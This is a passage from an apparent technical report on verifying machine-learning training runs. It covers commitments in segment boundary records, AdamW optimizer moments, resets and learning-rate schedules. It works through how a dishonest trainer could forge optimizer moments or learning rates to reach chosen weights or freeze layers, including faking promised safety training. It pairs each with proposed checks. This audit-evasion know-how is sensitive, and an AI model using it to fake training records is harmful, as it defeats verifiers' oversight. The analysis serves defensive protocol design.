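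A learning rate that follows a fixed formula passes this test, but the momentum buffer fails it. The run above reached a weight of 0.72 with a buffer of 1.8. A run that starts at W = 0.8 with an empty buffer also reaches 0.72 after one step, but its buffer is then 0.8, so its next weight is 0.576 instead of 0.486. Both runs are computed correctly, so the buffer can't be recovered from the weight alone.

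Recording the last two weights would work better. In the example, (0.9 − 0.72)/0.1 gives back the buffer of 1.8. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the subtraction loses digits, so the recovered buffer could differ slightly from the original. The method also fails for AdamW, because one difference between weights can't determine two moments.

The rule must also take little compute to apply. A verifier could in principle recompute any buffer by repeating the run from the first step, but segments are meant to avoid that work.

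### The fields of a boundary record

The following record is enough for a typical run with a fixed program and dataset.

| Field | Content | What a prover could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment | the weights as the optimizer stores them | splice in another model |
| Commitment to other state | moments, loss scaler, running averages, buffers | choose new moments for the next segment |
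| Global step | updates since the start, and batches drawn if that count differs | repeat or skip part of the schedule |
| Data position | the next place in the declared order of examples | repeat favourable batches |
| Generator key and counter | the values that determine the next random number | try several random draws and keep the best |
| Program hash | code, hyperparameters, schedule, sampling rule, arithmetic | follow different rules in different segments |
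| Dataset root | one hash that covers all the examples | change the data at a boundary |
| Previous record's hash | a hash of the whole preceding record | replace an earlier record later |
| Boundary type | continuation or fresh start | reset the optimizer wherever that helps |

The segment check must use the public fields as inputs. If a record gives the global step as 5,000 but the check takes the step count from a private input, the prover can publish one number and train with another. The check should also confirm that the counters at the end of the segment follow from those at the start. Akgül and colleagues hash the step, the epoch, the learning rate and a schedule identifier into their record of each update, but this helps only if the update rule uses the same values.

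Many random number generators compute each number from a fixed key and a counter that increases with every draw, so the key and counter are their entire state. For other generators, the record needs a commitment to the full internal state. The dataset root usually comes from a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A short list of intermediate hashes can then prove an example's position in the dataset. Akgül and colleagues include each example's source, licence and preprocessing in its hash, so the root also commits the prover to those claims.

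A program hash prevents the prover from changing the rules between segments, but it does not reveal what the program contains. Liu and Sharma point out that a prover could embed undeclared training data in the program as constants and then claim a clean dataset. They measure the size of the compiled program and require it to stay below a limit. A verifier who can read the program can look for embedded data directly.

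The state commitments already link the segments, so the composition argument does not use the previous record's hash. The hash fixes the order of the records and lets a verifier detect later replacements, because changing one record would alter every hash after it. It also lets a verifier trace branches that the trainer abandoned.

The prover must convert all of these values to bytes before hashing them. This conversion, called serialization, must always give the same bytes for the same state. Otherwise an honest prover who saves a state on eight GPUs and reloads it on sixteen may produce a different hash and break the chain. The program should therefore fix the name, order, shape, number format and byte order of every array, regardless of how the trainer spreads it across machines.

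Different states must also give different bytes. If the prover simply joins the digits of two fields, step 12 with position 3 and step 1 with position 23 both become "123" and have the same hash. Fixed field lengths prevent this. Liu and Sharma also label each kind of data, so that nobody can present the hash of one kind as the hash of another.

### Continuation and fresh start

When a segment continues the previous one, it starts from the entire state in which that segment ended. A fresh start keeps only the weights. The optimizer's moments usually go back to zero and the step count to its starting value, while the program declares new values for the data position and the random number generator.

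A fresh start fits into the composition argument as one more function. Let R be the rule that keeps the weights and sets everything else to the declared values. A run with N_1 steps, a fresh start and N_2 further steps then ends in the state

F_2^{N_2}(R(F_1^{N_1}(S_0)))

where F_1 and F_2 may use different datasets or hyperparameters. Since R is public and leaves the prover nothing to choose, the argument is as strong as before. The verifier checks that the weight commitment has not changed and computes the rest of the starting state independently.

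The two boundary types give different models. In the one-weight example, a continuation after step 2 leads to 0.486 and a fresh start leads to 0.648. Either is legitimate if it is declared in the program. A prover who could choose the type at each boundary after seeing the results would have two options each time, so ten boundaries would allow 1,024 possible runs. The program should list the planned fresh starts before training begins, and the record should include the type of each boundary so that the verifier can check it against that list.

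Fine-tuning often has to start with fresh optimizer state, because developers commonly release a base model's weights without the state from training. Akgül and colleagues start from a public hash of the base weights. Their public inputs include no initial moments, so the program has to specify that these are zero. Otherwise, the first segment has the same gap as the weights-only boundary in the example.

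Another reason to commit to the weights separately from the rest of the state is that anyone who downloads a released base model can then check its weights against the last record of that model's training run. With a single hash over the complete state, they would also need the unreleased optimizer moments. Both commitments must still be in the same record, or a prover could combine the weights from one boundary with the moments from another.

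### Fixing the first and last records

A chain of valid segments proves only that its last state follows from its first. A prover who can choose the first state could start from a stolen model, which Jia and colleagues guard against, or from one trained on undeclared data. The verifier must therefore be able to derive the starting state from public information, such as a declared random seed and initialization rule or the published weights of a base model. Liu and Sharma's verifier holds the initial weights and optimizer state. The first record in their chain contains a hash of the two, the program hash, and a number valid for only one attempt.

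To allow fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma make no claim about where the starting weights came from. They assume that a trainer can't hide much undeclared information in those weights because the verifier can inspect them. This is optimistic for a large model, since nobody can inspect billions of weights and tell which data produced them. A verifier who cares about the base model's data needs a chain for the base model too.

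If the first record of a run is not dated, a prover could train several models in private and then publish that record for only the most successful run. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a notary, such as a public registry, record the hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the program before training starts.

At the end of the chain, the verifier serializes the released weights, computes their commitment with the disclosed salt and compares it with the one in the last record. If the developer releases rounded weights or a running average, the verifier also has to check that they follow from the committed state. The step count in the last record should equal the total declared in the program. Liu and Sharma's verifier accepts any checkpoint that the trainer registered along the chain. That is reasonable for checking which data went into the model, but it would let a trainer who promised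 10,000 steps stop at whichever checkpoint scored best.

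## What a prover gains when optimizer moments are not committed

In the one-weight example with momentum, a prover who could choose the buffer could also choose the next weight. AdamW keeps two moments, m and v, for every weight, and a prover who can choose both has more options. The prover can move the whole model to any weights in one correctly computed step, or hold selected layers almost still for thousands of steps.

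### Reaching chosen weights in one step

Suppose the boundary record commits to the weights, the step count and the schedule, but not to the moments. The prover wants the next step to end at a target weight W*. The gradient depends on the current weights and the batch, not on the moments, so the prover can compute it first and then solve the AdamW update for m. The average after the step has to be

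m_t = (1 − β₁^t) · (√v̂_t + ε) · ((1 − η_t · λ) · W_{t−1} − W*) / η_t

and the starting value that produces it is

m_{t−1} = (m_t − (1 − β₁) · g_t) / β₁

Late in training the bias corrections are close to 1, so this example ignores them. It has no weight decay, a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 0.1 and v = 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. Moving a weight from 1 to 2 in one step requires m_t = 0.1 · (1 − 2)/0.001 = −100. The prover therefore starts the segment with m = −111.1, which becomes about −100 when the first step averages in the gradient. The weight is then 1 + 0.001 · 100/0.1 = 2.

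Every weight has its own m, so the prover can solve for all of them at once. This takes one gradient computation and a little arithmetic per weight. If the last boundary falls one step before the end of the run, the prover can make the final weights match, to within rounding, those of a stolen model or a model trained on undeclared data.

Ordinary gradient clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits the gradient before the gradient enters the optimizer's moving average. A limit on the update itself would help. In its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin, an open-source language-model project, clipped any update whose norm (overall size) exceeded the average of recent norms by more than two standard deviations. But the history of recent norms is also part of the training state, so a prover who can choose that history can use it to set the limit.

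### Steering through a longer segment

A verifier could require segments of, say, 100 steps. The prover would then seem to need 99 further gradients in advance, each of which depends on the weights reached along the way. Inflating both moments makes those gradients irrelevant. If v starts at a huge value V and m at a matching value M, new gradients barely change either average. After k steps m is about β₁^k · M and v about β₂^k · V. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the total movement over n steps is

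W_n − W_0 ≈ −η · (M/√V) · r · (1 − r^n)/(1 − r), where r = β₁/√β₂

With the default constants, r is about 0.9005, and for 100 steps the factor after M/√V is about 9.05. The prover moves the weight from 1 to 2 by setting M = −110.6 · √V. If V is 10¹⁰, gradients of around 0.1 change the result by about one part in ten million.

The prover therefore knows where the segment will end without running it. A similar shortcut defeated Jia and colleagues' original scheme. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) drew a straight line from random weights to a stolen model's weights and presented points along it as checkpoints. They declared a tiny learning rate, so the verifier's replay hardly moved the weights, and each checkpoint was within the verifier's tolerance of the last. They also found a fix, which is to scale the tolerance to the size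 of the update, but it would not stop a prover with forged moments, because the replay then does move the weights from one checkpoint to the next.

Checking the largest updates doesn't help either. Jia and colleagues proposed this check on the assumption that fakes contain unusually large updates. It would select a forged jump, but a verifier who loaded the prover's moments would reproduce that jump. Requiring a bit-for-bit match at least forces the prover to run the steps, but they still produce the weights the prover wanted.

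### An adversarial update rule that fell short

One experiment appears to show that such steering is hard. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues let an attacker control the optimizer, which their main threat model excludes, and tested whether a specially designed update rule could reach a stolen model's weights without using more resources than honest training.

Their attacker started from a fresh model and trained normally for a few steps, recording each update. It then found the weighted combination of those updates that came closest to the stolen weights, moved there, and repeated the process ten times per epoch. The attacker would present the mixing coefficients as hyperparameters of an unusual optimizer. Fang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, using the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The distance to the stolen weights fell steadily but was still well above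 zero after 200 epochs, as many as honest training takes. Five repetitions gave nearly the same result.

The attacker in this experiment could choose only a few coefficients per round, and every move had to be a combination of updates that training had produced. A handful of updates can't be combined to reach an arbitrary setting of ResNet-20's weights, of which there are about 270,000. Choosing the starting moments freely gives the prover one adjustable number per weight, so it can move each weight independently. The prover also doesn't have to justify an unusual optimizer, because the declared one is ordinary AdamW.

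Fang and colleagues' other experiments support this reading. They tried training examples one at a time, and none moved the attacker's model closer to the stolen one. Real gradients seem hard to steer towards chosen weights, at least with the methods they tried, but forged moments don't rely on gradients. Fang and colleagues suggest extending commitments from the data to other parts of the protocol.

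### Checking that the moments are plausible

Honest training could not have produced m = −111 alongside v = 0.01. Both moments average the same gradients, so a large m requires a large v. A verifier could test for this without any commitment to the moments. If both started at zero, then after t steps

m = (1 − β₁) · Σ β₁^k · g_{t−k}

v = (1 − β₂) · Σ β₂^k · g²_{t−k}

where k runs from 0 to t − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Splitting each term of m into (β₁/√β₂)^k and β₂^{k/2} · g_{t−k} gives

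|m| ≤ (1 − β₁) · √(Σ (β₁²/β₂)^k) · √(Σ β₂^k · g²_{t−k})

The last root equals √(v/(1 − β₂)), and the first sum is at most 1/(1 − β₁²/β₂). Therefore

|m| ≤ (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁²/β₂)) · √v

For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the constant is 7.27, so |m| can be at most 7.27 · √v. With v = 0.01, an honestly computed m can't exceed 0.727 in absolute value, and the forged value exceeds this limit by a factor of about 150. The test takes little computation, since it only checks that m² is at most 52.9 · v for each weight.

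Any smaller constant could make an honest run fail the test, because gradients that grow by 11% at every step can bring a run arbitrarily close to the bound. The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, so an honest run could fail even with this constant if its moments are stored in 8 bits and rounded to the nearest value. A steady gradient of nearly 8√v can then leave the stored v unchanged while m grows towards the gradient.

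A prover who passes the test can still steer the weights. If a weight starts at the test's limit and its later gradients are zero, it drifts by 7.27 · r/(1 − r), or about 66 learning rates, as m decays. The prover can come close to this zero-gradient case by inflating both moments, since the test constrains only their ratio. In honest training, a weight with a perfectly steady gradient moves one learning rate per step, so each boundary lets the prover move every weight about 66 steps' worth in a chosen direction.

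At a learning rate of 0.001, the drift is 0.066, so moving a weight from 1 to 2 takes 16 boundaries instead of one. The OPEN-1B run, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, would have had 809 boundaries between segments. Many language models are trained with β₂ = 0.95, which lowers the constant to 1.16 and the drift to about 14 times the learning rate. This slows the attack, but the prover still chooses the direction of the drift.

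### Freezing selected layers

The plausibility test also misses the opposite abuse, in which the prover inflates v. AdamW divides each update by √v, so multiplying v by a million makes the updates a thousand times smaller, and a larger v only makes the test easier to pass.

The excess shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step and takes about 13,800 steps to fall to the size of the true v (0.999^13,800 is about one millionth). Halfway through, updates are still about 3% of their proper size. With β₂ = 0.95, the excess falls to the same level in about 270 steps, but the prover can restore it at every segment boundary.

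Each weight has its own v, so the prover can choose which layers to freeze. A provider who has promised to train some behaviour out of a model could run every declared step on the declared data but barely change the layers that produce the behaviour. This saves no computation, but it lets the provider deliver a model that the promised training has hardly affected.

Two side effects limit the attack. First, AdamW applies weight decay separately from the moments, so frozen weights still shrink. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, they would fall to about a quarter of their size over 13,800 steps. At a fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, they would lose only 1.4%, so fine-tuning is the easier target. Second, the loss may spike as the freeze wears off. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces some loss spikes to periods when v is far above the current squared gradients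 and decays too slowly to respond to new ones, and a forged v creates the same condition.

Gradient clipping gives the verifier some protection. If the program limits the norm of the whole gradient to 1, the squared gradients sum to at most 1 at every step. The entries of v in an honest run then also sum to at most 1, so the verifier can reject any v with a larger total. Marin used this limit at first and typically saw norms of about 0.2, which imply a total v of about 0.04. A prover could then inflate v across the whole model only 25-fold, which slows training by a factor of five. But in a layer that holds 1% of the total, the prover could inflate v about 2,400-fold and slow that layer by a factor of 49. More checks of this kind would narrow the prover's choices but not eliminate them.

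### Carrying the moments over

The direct remedy is the full boundary record, which commits to m and v so that the next segment must start from them. It requires the storage and hashing described earlier.

This remedy doesn't affect training at all. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, tested it while studying computers that lose power on a schedule, such as satellites in the Earth's shadow. Mitra fine-tuned a small GPT-2-style language model with AdamW for 1,500 steps, using five random seeds. Runs that restored the full optimizer state after each interruption reached a perplexity of 24.863, exactly the same as uninterrupted runs. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

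### Resetting them to zero

A program can instead declare a fresh start at certain boundaries, which sets both moments to zero and restarts the step count. A declared fresh start is as secure as carrying the moments over, but it changes the training.

The first step after a reset is unusually large. Each average contains only one gradient, so m̂ equals g, √v̂ equals |g|, and every weight moves by the full learning rate, however noisy its gradient is. Once the averages include many gradients, a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by about 0.23 times the learning rate per step. Trainers therefore lower the learning rate after a reset and gradually raise it again, which is called warm-up.

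In Mitra's language-model test, clearing both moments and warming up again raised perplexity 3%, from 24.863 to 25.609, when interruptions were short and frequent. With long interruptions, it rose to 25.211. Both increases were far larger than the differences between seeds. On an image classifier trained with momentum, clearing the buffer lowered accuracy from 86.07% to 85.50%, or to 85.12% with warm-up. For the classifier, the differences between seeds were nearly as large as the effect.

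Other researchers reset the moments on purpose and report better models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *SPAM* to limit the damage from gradient spikes, which can be up to a thousand times larger than typical gradients. In their simulation, m took about 50 steps to recover from one spike, and v was still affected after more than 200. SPAM clears both moments every 500 steps, then warms up for 150, and it also shrinks extreme gradients. It beat Adam on language models at every size tested, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For the largest, perplexity fell from 16.13 to 14.66, though ordinary norm clipping alone lowered it to 15.22.

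These comparisons combine resets with a new kind of clipping, so they don't isolate the effect of the resets. The paper's tests of the reset interval are more useful here. On a 130-million-parameter model, results improved as the interval shrank from 2,500 steps to 500, then worsened as it shrank further. Leaving out the warm-up hurt performance considerably.

Number formats may explain part of the benefit. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, point out that v changes very little at each step, so in a coarse format the new value often rounds back to the old one. They calculate that this happens at about 95% of steps in bfloat16 with β₂ = 0.999, once v has reached its usual size. Clearing v lets it respond again for a while. They trained a 100-million-parameter model in 32-bit arithmetic and varied only the format of the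 stored moments:

| Format of the moments | Validation loss without resets | With periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.155 | 3.161 |
| bfloat16 | 3.181 | 3.158 |
| 8-bit | 3.193 | 3.159 |
| 4-bit | 3.199 | 3.166 |

Resets helped in every low-precision format but hurt slightly in 32-bit. Huang and colleagues ran all their pre-training experiments in bfloat16, so some of their gain may come from unsticking v rather than from removing spikes. A trainer who keeps 32-bit moments shouldn't expect the same improvement.

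ReLoRA, an older method, provides weaker evidence. It trains small low-rank matrices, merges them into the weights at intervals, and clears most of the optimizer state each time. Plain LoRA trains such matrices without the merges and resets. Huang and colleagues reproduce published perplexities at 1 billion parameters of 18.33 for ReLoRA, 19.21 for LoRA and 15.56 for ordinary Adam. At 350 million parameters, however, ReLoRA did worse than LoRA (29.08 against 25.58). The low-rank restriction probably accounts for much of the gap to Adam, so we can infer little from these figures about resets in full training.

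A single planned optimizer reset seems tolerable even in a very large run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training an open model with 375 billion parameters for 210,000 steps, then keeping only the weights, restarting the step counter and warming up over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 before the boundary and 1.10 over the next 100 steps, and it ended the second phase at 0.98. The training data changed at the same boundary, so these levels are not comparable and the rise can't be attributed to the reset. Training was unstable in both phases, but the developers had to return to an earlier checkpoint less often after the reset (4.6 times per 100,000 steps, down from 13.8). The new data may have contributed to that as well.

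Sometimes the old moments no longer fit the model. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes a network that grows from three layers to six and then nine. Its developers clear the optimizer state at each stage because the new layers have no gradient history and the old averages come from a shallower network.

Resets therefore suit planned phase changes better than routine segment boundaries. With a boundary every 100 steps, as in OPEN-1B, a 150-step warm-up would not finish before the next reset. Longer segments would ease the problem, but the verifier would have more to check in each one.

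### Rebuilding them from earlier steps

The program could also have the verifier recompute the moments from past gradients. The influence of old gradients decays, so a limited stretch of history gives a good approximation. The influence of the starting value falls below 1% after 44 steps for m and after about 4,600 for v, or after only 90 for v if β₂ = 0.95.

Reconstructing the moments exactly requires gradients from the weights the run had at each of those steps. A replay that started with the wrong moments would diverge from the original run, so the prover would have to save and commit to the weights at every step. It is simpler to compute gradients on the preceding batches at the boundary weights, without updating the weights, and average them. The result differs from the moments of an uninterrupted run, but the prover can't influence it because it depends only on committed data and a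 public rule. For a 100-step segment, 90 extra gradients nearly double the work, and 4,600 multiply it by 47.

The prover could still manipulate the moments if the verifier accepted approximate values. *LayerCheck* (2026), which recovers from crashes using slightly outdated moments, proves that v changes by at most 2 · (1 − β₂^S) · G² over S steps, where G is the largest possible gradient. For 100 steps and β₂ = 0.999, that is 0.19 · G². This bound helps show that training still converges, but it would be far too loose as a tolerance. For a typical weight, v is much smaller than G², so the prover could choose almost any value for it.

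Experience with partial reconstruction is also discouraging. Mitra kept a faded copy of m and discarded v, which reversed only about 21% of the perplexity increase caused by clearing both, and made results worse for one seed in five. The copy of m would still need a commitment. When loss spikes threatened Marin's run at 80,000 steps, the developers rebuilt the optimizer state offline, including the history for their update filter. Gradients stayed steady for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned, and the developers concluded that the model's architecture was the cause. A verifier could accept such a rebuilt state only if the developers had also published the rule and data used to produce it.

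## Learning-rate schedules and step counters

A prover who forges optimizer moments can change each weight separately. The learning rate is a single number that scales the whole update, so controlling it is less useful for cheating, but a prover who controls it can exploit it at every step.

### The schedule as a function of the step

A schedule gives the learning rate η_t for each step t of the run. Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises linearly to its peak η_max over T_w steps:

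η_t = η_max · t / T_w

A cosine schedule then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave until it reaches η_min at the final step T. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual form:

η_t = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · (t − T_w) / (T − T_w)))

The total number of steps, T, is the horizon. It affects every rate after warm-up.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) instead holds the rate at η_max and lowers it only in the last fraction α of the run. Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, put that fraction at 10% to 20% in typical runs. With a linear decay, the rate after warm-up is

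η_t = η_max, for t ≤ (1 − α) · T

η_t = η_max · (T − t) / (α · T), for later steps

The Japanese models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) use a decay that multiplies the peak learning rate by one minus the square root of the fraction of the decay completed. A quarter of the way through, the rate is 50% of its peak, whereas a linear decay would give 75%. The program therefore has to specify the shape of the decay as well as its endpoints.

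### Why the current rate is not enough

Ignoring warm-up, a cosine schedule that decays from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ has a learning rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ at its midpoint. A record containing only this rate would match both step 50,000 of a 100,000-step run and step 100,000 of a 200,000-step run, where the rate falls half as fast. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the current rate is even less informative because it is the same throughout the constant phase.

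The record must also include the global step, which counts from the start of the run. Suppose the prover resumes the cosine run halfway with a local counter that restarts at zero. The rate jumps to 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of the declared 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. Over the second half of the run it averages 2.51 × 10⁻⁴, about 3.2 times the declared average of 0.79 × 10⁻⁴. Each half follows the cosine formula, so a segment check that takes its step count from the prover would accept both.

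Short segments can instead keep the learning rate too low. With a 2,000-step warm-up and a counter that restarts every 100 steps, the rate would never exceed 5% of its scheduled peak.

Training software stores the information that determines the learning rate in several places. According to the Kempner Institute, KempnerForge stores the current training phase number outside the scheduler state and uses it to recompute any phase-specific scaling of the rate. A prover who committed only to the scheduler state could therefore choose the phase, and with it the rate. *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer* shows that OLMo-core saves the maximum number of steps together with the global step and the number of tokens seen.

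### The counter in Adam's bias correction

AdamW's bias correction also uses a step count. If the count does not match the moments, the update has the wrong size even when the learning rate is correct.

Suppose a restart clears the moments but keeps a late count. After one gradient g, the averages are m = (1 − β₁) · g and v = (1 − β₂) · g². Because t is large, both 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t are close to 1 and the correction does nothing. Ignoring the tiny ε, the step measured in learning rates is

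(1 − β₁) · |g| / √((1 − β₂) · g²) = (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂) = 0.1 / 0.0316 ≈ 3.16

for the default constants. If the gradient stays the same, the k-th step is (1 − β₁^k)/√(1 − β₂^k) learning rates long. This grows to about 6.6 at step 12 and is still 3.2 at step 100.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, traced loss spikes to this error. Their method regularly switches some connections off and others on, and the new connections have empty Adam moments but a step count from late in training. On a 240-million-parameter language model, the loss jumped after each switch. When they kept the Adam state of the reactivated weights, the spikes shrank or disappeared. That state is normally unavailable, so they instead give reactivated weights their own counters and a short warm-up. A boundary record for such a run must also include those counters.

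Keeping the moments but setting the count to 1 cuts the next update to about 32% of its proper size, as mentioned earlier. To see why, suppose the gradient has been steady, so that m = g and v = g². The correction divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001, so the step is

(|g| / (1 − β₁)) / √(g² / (1 − β₂)) = √(1 − β₂) / (1 − β₁) ≈ 0.32

learning rates, where the correct value is 1. It shrinks further, to 0.15 at step 12, and doesn't recover to 0.9 until about step 1,660.

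Both results depend on β₂. At 0.95, the value LLM-jp-4's developers used, clearing the moments but keeping a late step count makes the first step 0.45 times the learning rate, while keeping the moments but setting the count to 1 makes it 2.24 times. Both errors fall to about 10% within six steps.

The optimizer's step count can also differ from the global step deliberately. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Adam for reinforcement learning that restarts the count but keeps the moments whenever the training target changes. On ten Atari games, this version scored 65.7% on a scale normalized to human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% when the moments were cleared as well. The record should therefore store the optimizer's count separately from the global step, and the program should declare what happens to each at a fresh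 start.

### Skipped steps

After an overflow, the trainer usually skips the update, so the data position advances but the optimizer's moments and step count do not. According to the PyTorch documentation quoted in the forum thread *`optimizer.step()` before `lr_scheduler.step()` error using GradScaler*, skips are expected in the first few iterations and then once every few hundred or thousand iterations. If the trainer adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, PyTorch recommends deciding once for the whole group whether to skip.

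*ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes how an optimizer that rejects invalid updates can keep its moments and step count consistent. The optimizer computes the new moments with a provisional count, then saves the moments and count only if the update passes.

Software differs on whether the schedule advances after a skipped update. The training code in *async log allreduce* advances it only after a successful update, and by the number of examples instead of by one step. A script that calls the scheduler after every batch advances it even when the update is skipped. Ten skipped updates by the middle of a 100,000-step cosine schedule change the learning rate by only about 0.03%. That is harmless for the model, but an auditor who requires identical bits and assumes the wrong convention would reject an honest run.

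The verifier must also confirm that each overflow occurred, since a prover could otherwise discard unwelcome batches by reporting false overflows. Some trainers also skip updates for other reasons. The optimizer in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* skips a step when the loss is far above its recent average, and it can apply the same test to the gradient norm. It skips nothing until its window of recent values is half full, so a prover who could empty the window at a segment boundary would prevent skipping until the window was half full again.

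### Schedules that depend on results

Some schedules depend on how training is going. A reduce-on-plateau rule might cut the rate tenfold when the validation loss, measured on held-out examples, has not improved in five evaluations. The limit of five (called the patience), the size of the cut and the smallest improvement that counts are part of the program. The training state has to include the current rate, the best loss so far and the number of evaluations since that loss was recorded. Early stopping needs the same loss and count but ends the run instead of cutting the rate.

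If a schedule cuts the learning rate after five evaluations without improvement, the prover must commit to the running count at each segment boundary. Otherwise, it can prevent the cut by clearing the count there. With an evaluation every 1,000 steps and a boundary every 4,000, the count would never reach five. The prover must also commit to the validation set before training, or it could choose examples that trigger the cut at a convenient moment. The segment check has to recompute the validation loss, which adds computation. When two losses are nearly equal, rounding differences between machines can change the decision, so a verifier who tolerates small differences needs a rule for near-ties.

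Developers often choose the start of a WSD decay by looking at results. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the decay starts from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a rule that a verifier could reapply. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) evaluated a few checkpoints on search and recommendation tasks and started the decay from the best one, which was not the latest because search results tended to worsen late in the constant phase. A verifier could check that choice only if the program specified how to combine the task scores.

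A schedule can depend on another run. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), the constant phase lasts until the validation loss of a separate baseline model levels off. If the baseline finishes first, the developers can declare the resulting step count as a fixed number, and the verifier can follow the schedule without checking the baseline.

Batch-size ramps are simpler when they follow declared thresholds, but the program must specify whether it counts steps or tokens. LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model trained for 3 million steps with 512 sequences per batch, then 500,000 steps with 2,048. Halfway through its steps, it had trained on only 35% of its tokens. A ramp also lengthens the optimizer's memory, measured in tokens. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) estimates an average's memory at B/(1 − β) tokens for a batch of B tokens. At β₂ = 0.95, the memory of v in this run grew from about 42 million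 tokens to 168 million. If the trainer adjusts the batch size in response to measured gradients, those measurements are also part of the state.

### How much an uncommitted rate gives away

Suppose the record fixes everything except the rate. AdamW's update is

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t · (λ · W_{t−1} + m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε))

The committed values determine everything in the outer brackets, so a prover who chooses the learning rate controls only how far the weights move along one line at each step. In a run the size of OPEN-1B, the prover could choose 80,957 rates, one per step, which is too few to steer 1.6 billion weights to arbitrary values. Forged moments would give the prover 3.2 billion free numbers at every segment boundary.

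A prover who is free to choose the learning rate can still abuse that freedom. At a rate of zero, the weights don't change, even through weight decay, so a prover could claim to have run a stage of safety training that left the model as it was. A prover could also use high rates on favoured batches and rates near zero on the others, which would change how much each example counts without altering the committed dataset or its order. Momentum makes such selection less precise. With β₁ = 0.9, only about a tenth of a gradient's influence through m falls in its own step. To suppress 90% of that influence, the prover would have to keep the rate low for 22 steps, which would suppress other batches too. Finally, a prover could compute the gradient once at each step, try many rates, and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark.

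If the program fixes the schedule but the record omits the step, the prover can choose only where on the schedule to resume at each boundary. A log of the rates, like the metadata that Jia and colleagues keep, prevents these abuses only if the verifier compares the entries with the declared schedule. The program can publish the rates as a table, which also avoids differences between software libraries in the last digit of a cosine. For 80,957 steps at four bytes each, the table takes about 324 kilobytes.

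### What re-warming does to a model

Honest developers also face a choice of rate when they continue training a finished model, because a cosine schedule leaves it at a very low one. Raising the rate again is called re-warming. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on a 405-million-parameter model whose rate had fallen to 3 × 10⁻⁵:

| New peak rate | Peak rise in loss on the old data, continuing on the same dataset | Continuing on a new dataset |
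|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The experiments cleared the optimizer state between phases, which could itself raise the loss. But the loss did not rise on the same dataset for the model that stayed at the low rate, so the higher rate is the more likely cause. Still, models learned the new data better when the rate was re-warmed and then lowered again than when it was held constant.

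*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared repeated re-warming with a schedule that returns to a constant rate, using a 570-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and then 100 billion of code. Average benchmark accuracy was 38.58% with re-warming and 40.09% with the constant-rate schedule. When half the second-stage data came from the old web text, the scores were 46.37% and 46.81%, so mixing in old data mattered much more than the schedule. The constant-rate scores are the better of two settings.

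Re-warming may not always be harmful. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that training with fixed weight norms stayed stable when resumed at a high learning rate without warm-up.

A WSD run can avoid re-warming by continuing from a checkpoint saved before the decay. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose rate had decayed less reached a lower loss on a new domain, and it recommends releasing such versions. It is less clear whether WSD raises the loss in the original run. In *IMU-1* (2026), WSD with a 20% decay matched cosine at a training loss of 3.125. A 10% decay gave 3.234, worse than the 3.188 with no decay at all, which suggests that noise between runs is as large as some of these differences. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral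 Optimization* (2026) found WSD worse than a tuned cosine at both lengths tested. The best peak rate also fell from 0.008 to 0.004 when the token budget rose from four to eight times the usual compute-optimal amount, so a rate tuned for a short run may be too high for an extension.

### Extending a run past its horizon

Suppose the 100,000-step cosine run has finished and its developers want to train for another 100,000 steps. A cosine recomputed for 200,000 steps gives a learning rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ at step 100,000, which is 5.5 times the rate the run has just reached. It also doesn't match the completed steps. At step 50,000 it gives 2.60 × 10⁻⁴, but the run used 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. No single cosine describes the extended run, so the record must include both functions and the step at which the second replaces the first.

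To extend a WSD run, the trainer goes back to the last checkpoint before the decay and discards the steps after it. *CoPeP* (2026) does this with protein models, training for 100,000 steps on each dataset and discarding the last 10,000 before moving to the next. Training on the sixth dataset therefore starts at effective step 450,000, although the trainer has computed 500,000 steps. The global step should continue from the record where the new branch starts, and the previous record's hash identifies that record.

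The developers can authorize the change with a signed amendment. It should state:

- the hash of the program it changes and the hash of the new program
- the boundary record at which it takes effect
- the new schedule and horizon
- which counters continue and which restart

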